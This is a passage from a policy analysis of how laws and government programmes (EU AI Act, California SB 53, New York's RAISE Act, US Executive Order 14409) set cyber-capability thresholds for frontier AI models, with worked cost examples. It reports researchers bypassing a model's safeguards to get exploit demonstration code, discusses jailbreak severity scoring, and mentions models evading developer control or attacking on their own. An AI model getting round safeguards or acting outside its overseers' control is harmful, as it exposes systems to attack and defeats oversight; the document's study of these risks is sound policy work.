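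The argument does not apply to a model that is still well ahead of the open alternatives. Restricting such a model prevents the most harm in the months before others catch up, which is also when early access helps defenders most.

Once criminals run models on their own machines, organisations lose the protection of the developer's monitoring, but patches, backups and the ability to isolate compromised machines still work against any attacker. These measures are worth having whenever comparable open-weight models arrive, so an organisation can start on them without predicting the date.

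## Thresholds in law and government policy

A developer that sets its own threshold can also change it. Laws and government policies could set the threshold instead, but most of those in force in late 2026 specify only which companies or models they cover, usually by the amount of computation used in training. They let the developer decide how much cyber capability is too much. The main exception is a US threshold based on cyber capability itself, but its level is classified.

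The exploit-writing model in the earlier example took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Suppose the developer now trains a successor with one trillion parameters on 34 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as before, that takes

6 × 10¹² × 3.4 × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ operations

The successor model exceeds the compute thresholds that US and European lawmakers have chosen for the most advanced models. The original model falls below all of them, although it solved 55 per cent of its exploit tasks.

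### The compute trigger of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government when they trained a potential dual-use foundation model. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. These thresholds were provisional, and the Commerce Department was to replace them with better technical conditions.

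A company could work out whether it was covered even before training began. A covered company had to report its training plans, its protection of the model weights and the results of its red-team tests. Until NIST had written guidance on such tests, the report had to include any results on finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The order required no further action after a worrying result. The developer of the successor model would have had to report its 95 per cent success rate, but the order would not have stopped the release.

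President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* reports that his administration also cancelled the requirement for developers to share safety test results. State law still uses the figure of 10²⁶ operations.

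### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act binds companies that offer AI models in the EU. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, but can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk.

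The Commission can also put a smaller model in the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it can consider benchmark results among other evidence. The Commission could use this power to include the original exploit-writing model, but it would first have to learn what the model can do, and the developer of a model below the compute threshold has no duty to send the Commission hacking test results.

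Once a model is in the class, its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act sets no maximum score for cyber capability.

These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, though a recall would do little about open weights that people have already downloaded. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

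### Cyber offence in the Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, of July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do not sign it have to show compliance by other means. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and names four risks that signatories must always assess. One is cyber offence. (The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.)

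The Code describes cyber offence as the risk of enabling sophisticated, large-scale attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can contribute by significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or significantly increasing the damage they can do. The description therefore covers a model that helps human criminals or carries out attacks alone.

For each of the four risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty about its tests and mitigations.

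The developer of the successor model might define its first tier as solving at least half of the 60 exploit tasks and its second as taking over a defended cyber range in at least half of all runs. If the successor solves 54 of the tasks but takes over the range in only two of 20 runs, it has reached the first tier but not the second. The developer would then have to show that its filters and identity checks make the risk at the first tier acceptable. If it could not, it would have to add mitigations and reassess the risk before going ahead or, if the model were already on the market, restrict or withdraw it.

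The condition about an unreached tier helps with saturation, because a developer whose model passes all of its tests needs a harder test or another measurable tier. The condition doesn't prevent a developer from setting the next tier so high that no model will reach it for years, although the developer would have to justify that choice to the Commission.

Companies would need to add to much of the wording in their frameworks to satisfy the Code. For example, OpenAI's definition of High contains no score, although its "indicative thresholds" are closer to a measurable tier. The Code requires signatories to give the Commission their full frameworks. They only have to publish summaries, and only where this helps to reduce systemic risk, so the Commission could know a figure that the public does not.

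The Code also requires testers to match the tools and effort that likely attackers could bring to the model. The developer must involve independent outside evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. After release, a signatory has five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

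The Code goes further than the AI RMF because it requires the developer to express its risk tolerance in measurable tiers and lets a regulator reject those tiers. By early December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to show which cyber tiers it will accept.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The fullest duties apply only to developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

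The revenue test is a step towards the approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) defend in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, in which laws on advanced AI cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. One advantage for cyber risk is that a company's protection against theft and its control over test runs matter for all its models. The disadvantage is that a small company can sell a dangerous model. If the invented developer had revenue of $100 million, SB 53 would require it to publish basic information about the successor and report serious incidents, but not to publish any thresholds.

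SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a type listed in the law, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user. A model giving a person expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons also qualifies, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

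This definition leaves out most of the harm in the earlier calculations. With open weights, the exploit-writing model led to 90 successful attacks a year, each causing $500,000 in damage. Even 2,000 such attacks, causing $1 billion in total damage, would not meet the definition, because no single incident is large enough. A ransomware group that used the model to shut down a national payment system might cause enough damage in one incident, but the attack would still not qualify because the group's members would be directing it. The definition better fits a self-directed attack like the one on Hugging Face, but the damage would have to be thousands of times greater than in an ordinary break-in.

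A large developer must write, publish, and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and these thresholds may have several tiers. It must also cover mitigations, outside assessments, the security of model weights, and risks from the developer's own use of its models. The law does not require thresholds to be measurable or specify the probability at which a risk becomes "material".

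The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 would be obvious choices, but the developer sets its own risk tolerance under both, so the only fixed numbers relevant to the threshold are those for the size of the harm.

Even so, SB 53 makes the thresholds that a large developer chooses enforceable. The developer has to comply with its published framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework promises identity checks for any model that solves half of the exploit tasks, and the company sells such a model without them, the attorney general has a clear case. But the company can argue about the wording if the framework promises checks only for a model with "significant" cyber capability. Developers thus have a reason to keep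 their thresholds vague. The fine is also small compared with the possible cost of a delay, $10 million in an earlier example, though a company would also have to consider its reputation.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with California law. The framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risks of sabotage by AI and loss of control over it. For each, it describes tiers of capability and the company's approach to mitigations. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. California can enforce only the framework, so anyone comparing the company's thresholds has to check which document each one comes from.

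### Other state laws

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's SB 53. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it also lets the developer choose the cyber threshold. The two laws differ more in oversight. New York's law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, compared with California's usual deadline of 15 days. Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

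A few state laws give legal weight to the AI RMF. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, offered a similar defence to companies that followed the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 and corrected their violations. Both defences depend on following a sound process, so a developer could qualify with almost any risk tolerance. Both laws also mainly concern non-cyber harms, such as discrimination.

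In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state regulation of AI, arguing that a patchwork of rules could stifle the industry. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so developers still have to plan for SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

### Executive Order 14409

The federal government's threshold comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and determining the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". This wording does not mention training compute or company revenue.

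The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), acting for the Department of War, and CISA, acting for the Department of Homeland Security, lead the work. They must consult several other officials, including the director of NIST, who acts for the Commerce Department. The order gives NIST only this consultative role, although Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* lists it with the NSA and CISA as an agency responsible for building the benchmark.

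NIST has an even smaller role in the decision. The order leaves the determination to the director of the NSA, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and other representatives of the Department of War, and does not list NIST among them. The phrase "such a determination" could refer to setting the threshold or to applying it to a particular model. The law firm Cooley takes the second view in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), which describes the director as making the designations. In practice the same official may well do both.

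The evidence is the classified benchmark results, which officials share with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Cooley contrasts this with the EU's public criteria. The contrast is fair about which models are covered, but the EU has no public cyber score either.

The order provides for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware. The developer can also help the government choose the trusted partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

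The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before a public launch. That is enough time for a lot of testing if the government has the computers and staff. In an earlier example, testers needed 59 runs to rule out a capability. If each run lasted 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, the testing would take about 105 days with one run at a time, but under 30 days with four at a time. However, "up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a developer could offer only a week.

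A designation does not prevent a developer from releasing a model. Section 3 rules out reading its provisions as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A developer can decline to take part, or release a covered model against the government's advice, without breaching the order. Critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary in practice, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) points to the export controls the Commerce Department placed on two Anthropic models ten days after the order.

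Developers that choose to take part have few formal protections. The order creates no rights they could enforce in court. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order also sets no deadlines for the government's answers, and that a developer can hardly contest a designation based on classified evidence and an undefined standard. Without deadlines, a developer could still be waiting for an answer on its planned launch date.

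The order also treats covered models as useful to defenders. CISA must help public bodies at federal, state and local level obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It must do the same for companies and institutions that run critical infrastructure, among them small banks, utilities and hospitals in rural areas. A separate clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, is to coordinate the search for software flaws, verify them and set priorities for distributing fixes. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse.

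The same analysis identifies three ways the review could miss dangerous models: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. Outsiders could learn that a developer had declined if the company announced it, but nobody without clearance could check whether the criteria were too narrow. For instance, a benchmark made up mostly of exploit-writing tasks might miss a model whose main strength was moving through networks.

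### The framework that the White House did not publish

A White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete by its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Observers had expected to see the details because the order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework (Axios, 2026, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*).

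The press has reported some of the contents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, and that the government would keep the models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. These precautions matter because the unreleased models would be an attractive target for thieves. The companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Companies that were not invited did not learn what was in it, so a small laboratory that trains a capable model may not know whether it should approach the government.

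The choice of trusted partners is also secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify. Their eligibility matters for public knowledge of cyber capability because most of the detailed published results come from the UK government's AISI.

The NSA has a leading role in the testing programme. On August 27, its deputy director did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News (2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It remained unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the covered models among the things that outsiders did not know. The White House does not appear to have released the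 framework by early December. The public can learn that GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy and that OpenAI rated the model Critical, but not whether the NSA has designated it as a covered frontier model.

### Testing agreements and the White House Accord

In May 2026, NIST's testing centre, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Edwards, the agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release, including in classified settings, with help from a task force of experts from several agencies. Anthropic and OpenAI had already made similar agreements with NIST.

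These tests require only the company's consent, whatever the model's level of capability. The results have no automatic consequences. The company decides whether to release the model, and the government can try to persuade it. The Congressional Research Service points out that the earlier agreements did not provide for public reports on the tests. They also did not cover every leading developer.

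The centre's capacity is another limit. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A developer that wants to compare its own cyber results with the government's can therefore rely less on new public reports from CAISSI than it could in July, when the centre and AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3.

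Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a separate voluntary agreement, on September 29, 2026. The companies promised to work to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The promise concerns what a model does without permission, so a model that hacks only when a customer tells it to could satisfy it, however capable the model is.

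According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies met administration officials on December 3 and agreed that by December 31 each would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for its controls. The Accord resembles the voluntary commitments companies made to the Biden administration in 2023, but Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, notes that it goes further in one respect, because the companies agreed to place outside experts inside their development process. Those experts could check whether a company follows its internal standards, but the company still writes those standards, and the Accord has no cyber threshold to compare them with.

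### Who sets the cyber threshold

| Regime | What triggers it | Who sets the cyber threshold | Is the threshold measurable? | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Nobody | There was none | Reports to the government |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | The developer, subject to the Commission's objections | Yes for signatories, but they need not publish it in full | Further mitigations, restriction, recall, fines |
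| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the fullest duties | The developer | Only if the developer makes it so | Fines for breaking its own framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | The developer | Only if the developer makes it so | Fines, with higher ones for repeated violations |
| Executive Order 14409 | A cyber capability above the threshold | The director of the NSA | Yes, but it is classified | Voluntary access for up to 30 days |
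| CAISI agreements | A company's consent | Nobody | There is none | Tests before and after release |
| White House Accord | A company's signature | Nobody | There is none | Internal standards and an outside auditor |

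## Whether regulators and developers can share one threshold

If developers knew the NSA's threshold, they could run the same test during training and plan their launches around the result. The government could check a developer's figures without starting from nothing, and customers would know that a rating meant the same thing at every company. A shared threshold would have to meet five requirements:

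1. It tracks harm, so that releasing a model above it is more dangerous than releasing one below it.
2. The developer and the regulator can both measure it, and get the same answer.
3. The developer can predict, before training ends, whether a model will cross it.
4. Neither side can get the answer it wants by gaming the test or moving the line.
5. It keeps its meaning as models improve.

The US government intervened in two model launches in June 2026, before the classified process was due. These cases show which questions a shared threshold would have to settle, but not how well the NSA's threshold works.

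### The export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic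 had 90 minutes to comply, and that nobody had previously used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration, including the older and less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

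Anthropic has an obvious interest in this finding, but CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* also reports that older commercial, open-source and Chinese models already had these capabilities. The cause is disputed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a rival claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission.

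Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (June 25, 2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 while the administration built its testing framework. This was the government's first such request to an American AI company before a release.

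OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the next day for about 20 companies, each approved by the government. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve individual customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI considered the model better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, and placed it below its Critical level. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later.

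In both cases the developer had tested its model and published a verdict. The government never published the result that would have satisfied it.

### Harm, and what exactly to measure

A test of the underlying model would give Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same score, although they had different safeguards and users. The government can use such a test to decide whether to examine a model. A separate test of the product with its safeguards can then inform the decision on release.

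The Fable 5 dispute was mostly about that second test. The best argument for the government is that if a simple request gets past the safeguards on a very capable model, a better one might get much more out of it, regardless of the flaws Amazon's researchers found. Anthropic answers that its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that the Amazon technique unlocked only requests within this margin. No tester had found a universal jailbreak. A red team could help settle the disagreement by trying to extend the Amazon technique to more harmful requests.

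Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The June proposal has no rule for combining the four scores, and different rules can give very different results. If assessors gave the Amazon technique 0, 1, 3 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, the sum would be 6 out of 12, which looks moderately serious. The product would be zero, because the technique gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools. Multiplying is closer to how the risk calculation works, but it makes the result very sensitive to which existing tools are used for comparison.

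In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) adds that even a good test of one model misses the risks of agents that share tools, data and permissions. She wants the government to assess the whole system and hold whoever assembles it accountable. That would bring the measurement closer to harm but make it much harder for regulators and developers to share, since a developer can't test every system its customers will build.

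LawAI, commenting on a California policy report, supports using different criteria to decide what each policy covers. A model's cyber capabilities may warrant protecting it against theft long before they make it too dangerous to sell. One test could serve both purposes if the score that triggers theft protection is lower than the one that bars sale.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

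A developer and a regulator can get comparable scores if they agree on tools, token budgets and the number of attempts, but a developer without security clearance cannot run a classified test.

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticizes the order but explains the security reason for classifying the benchmark. Adversaries who studied it might work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Secrecy also helps keep a test valid, because published tasks can end up in a model's training data. Publishing a task based on a flaw that nobody has fixed would also be dangerous.

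These are strong reasons to hide the tasks, but much weaker reasons to hide which kinds of capability trigger a review or how a review ended. De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable in principle. She points out that export-control rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She thinks officials should publish the categories of capability, the standard of evidence and the process by which the NSA director decides.

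Adam Conner is more concerned about abuse of power. Writing for the Center for American Progress, he accepts that the controls on Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. But without public rules, he argues, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. These cases are hypothetical, but secrecy makes them hard to rule out. An agency can game a secret threshold by moving it after seeing the test result, just as a developer can game a threshold by testing its own model carelessly. If the agency deposited the classified threshold with an inspector general before each test, someone with clearance could check whether it had been moved.

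Secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and the right has asked for the policy to be published. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, went to court to obtain it and received 132 pages of records in September. Marcus (2026), who saw the records, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

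### Prediction before training ends

De Mooy wants developers to be able to tell, before they finish training a model, whether the government will review it. Her comparison with encryption is weaker here, because developers don't choose a model's hacking ability the way an engineer chooses the length of a key.

A developer can still make a forecast. Suppose the shared threshold is a time horizon of 16 hours, and the developer's last model reached four hours. If the next model comes nine months later, and horizons double every 4.7 months as AISI estimated in February, the forecast is

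4 hours × 2^(9 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 15 hours

Doubling times of 4.1 and 5.0 months, the ends of AISI's range, give estimates of about 18 and 14 hours. The developer can't tell whether its model will fall above or below the threshold, but it knows to leave time for a review.

Training compute can be determined earlier and with more certainty, and De Mooy would keep it as a screen. She warns against defining risk by it, because developers can plan their training to stay under a compute limit, more efficient methods achieve the same ability with less compute, and further training that uses little compute can change what a model can do.

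In the GPT-5.6 case, OpenAI had shown officials the model's ability in advance but did not foresee the government's procedure. The government could make that procedure predictable without revealing any tests. De Mooy proposes a maximum period for review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a defined legal authority and gives its reasons. Each review would end in one of five outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law.

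A dangerous model could go on sale because the testers ran out of time. The fixed delay partly addresses this risk. The testers would have to explain what evidence they still needed, which is reasonable to ask of an agency holding up a product.

### A fixed line or a moving one

On the evidence in the Amazon report, neither a fixed threshold nor one that moves with the tools already available would have singled out Fable 5. A fixed threshold low enough to capture the reported behaviour would also have captured Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model to which a directive to Anthropic could not apply. The behaviour would not have crossed a moving threshold, because models already available could do the same. To justify controls on Anthropic alone, the government would have needed other evidence, such as the greater ability of the underlying model.

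Michael Daniel, a White House cyber coordinator under President Obama, questioned whether restrictions set adversaries back enough to justify the effect on law-abiding defenders. Open-source and foreign models are only months behind the US frontier, and Daniel told CyberScoop that "it's not like we're buying ourselves five to ten years". Jordan Rae Kelly, who worked on cyber policy in Trump's first administration, saw merit in the government's position but did not think it had been clear. She said older procedures, in which officials took days or weeks to decide what to do about a flaw, no longer work when discovery takes seconds and exploitation takes minutes.

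Both points can be right. A four-month delay is useful if defenders use it to fix flaws, but wasted if they can't get the model. This suggests that the government should use a fixed threshold to choose which models to test, so that a series of small improvements would not go unnoticed, and a moving threshold to choose which models to restrict. Each restriction would expire once comparable models were freely available. The weakness is that a foreign laboratory could end an American restriction overnight by publishing the weights of a comparable model, however much damage such models could do.

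### False alarms and missed dangers

A false alarm delays a model that was safe enough to release, and a missed danger leads to the release of an unsafe model. Developers bear most of the losses from a delay, while the victims of attacks bear most of the harm from a missed danger. Regulators bear neither, but the public is likely to blame them for a disaster.

In this invented example, 100 models take the same test and ten of them are too dangerous to release. As in the earlier calculation, a delay costs the developer $10 million, and a miss causes $200 million of damage, of which the developer bears $20 million. The table counts only the mistakes:

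| Score that triggers a restriction | Dangerous models missed | Safe models delayed | Cost to developers | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 45 | $450 million | $450 million |
| 50% | 1 | 18 | $200 million | $380 million |
| 60% | 3 | 5 | $110 million | $650 million |

Developers would set the threshold at 60 per cent. A regulator that the public judged only by its misses would set it at 40 per cent. The total cost is lowest at 50 per cent, which neither wants. They agree on every model's score, so better measurement would not end the disagreement.

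Changing who bears the costs would help regulators and developers share one threshold. If developers had to pay the full $200 million for each miss, they would choose 50 per cent too. Regulators would take delays more seriously if they had to report them publicly. De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, for how long and with what result.

The June cases caused harm of this kind. Legion, a legal technology company, sued over the directive, saying that losing access for its Canadian teams had significantly affected its business. Anthropic's new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one did, so some of the disruption continued after the controls ended. The risk consultancy RANE warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. This argument applies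 much more to restrictions than to testing.

Regulators and developers can more easily agree on a threshold for starting a review than on one for blocking a release, because a false alarm at the review stage adds some weeks of testing that the developer can plan for. After launch, a false alarm can cut off every customer in an evening, as it did with Fable 5 if Anthropic is right about the evidence.

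### Who certifies the result

Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA director the leading role in both setting the threshold and applying it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that combining these roles leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch mistakes. She also objects that the order has no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with access and calls the selection an industrial policy without accountability.

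The NSA knows more than any developer about what foreign attackers can do. But the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the agency's testers may still disagree with the developer's about how serious a finding is, and 30 days is a short time to resolve the disagreement and fix the problem. The center also doubts the capacity of CISA, which shares responsibility for the benchmark and has lost a third of its staff.

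The alternatives, government testing and outside audits, also have problems. The Associated Press reported that some critics fear closer ties between NIST's testing centre and the White House could lead officials to alter or mute its findings, while others hope the ties will bring it more money and influence. CNA reported that signatories of the White House Accord are to hire outside auditors, and that each company aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by January 31, 2027. Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the developer chooses and pays them.

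Whoever certifies the result will sometimes be wrong, so developers need a way to contest it. De Mooy calls for a written explanation, with secret details removed, and an appeal to a different authority. Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets a fair and transparent process. The company and its critics in government therefore disagree more about the evidence and procedure for using such a power than about whether it should exist.

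### What the proposed remedies would fix

Developers could plan best if the government published the categories of capability but kept the tasks secret. One category might be "finds and exploits unknown flaws in a fully updated browser without human help". The government could also publish practice tasks as difficult as the secret ones, which would help it detect gaming. Suppose a model solved 54 of 60 public tasks but only 33 of 60 secret ones, a gap of 35 percentage points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 16 points, so the testers could conclude that the model had probably seen the public answers, and rely on the secret score. But developers would still not know exactly where the threshold was, and the secret tasks would lose their value if they leaked or if the best models solved them all.

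Independent assessors would address the NSA's double role. Liu proposes federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for funding. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services. Liu concedes that another layer of assessment takes time and resources, though she thinks this is manageable. The larger weakness is that the centres would be less independent of the government than of the developers. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them and already has contracts with them.

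Using several indicators makes a threshold harder to game. De Mooy would combine a screen such as training compute with tests of dangerous capabilities, checks for changes after training, the form of release, the number of people the model reaches and incident reports. Someone then has to decide how to combine these indicators. Suppose five independent indicators each flag 5 per cent of safe models and 90 per cent of dangerous ones. If one flag is enough to restrict a model, 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, of safe models will be restricted. If all five indicators have to agree, testers will catch only 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, of dangerous models. Letting any one indicator trigger a review, but requiring several for a restriction, would limit both problems.

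A government could also set the acceptable risk and let each developer translate it into test scores. This answers the question that the AI RMF leaves open, because elected officials would then choose the risk tolerance for harm that falls on the public. But the translation remains uncertain. In the earlier example, the developer's experts believed that a test score of 80 per cent would give criminals a 12 per cent success rate, which adds exactly $5 million of damage a year. If the regulator's experts expected a success rate of 20 per cent from the same score, the added damage would be

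100 × (0.20 − 0.02) × $500,000 = $9 million

A regulator and a developer can share a risk threshold and still disagree about a release if their risk estimates differ. They could agree beforehand on whose estimate counts, or on a safety margin that covers both. The government would also have to divide its risk tolerance among companies, because ten developers that each add $5 million of risk add $50 million together, and an individual developer has no reason to calculate the total.

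Scheduled revision keeps a threshold from going out of date. Annual revision would be too slow for cyber capability, because at AISI's estimated pace, time horizons grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with about 1.6 times in three months. Revising every three months makes the requirements harder to predict, because a company could start training under one version and finish under another. One solution is to base the required tests on the version in force when training starts, and the required safeguards on the newest version at release. The developer would know the cost of the review in advance, but the required safeguards could still become stricter during training.
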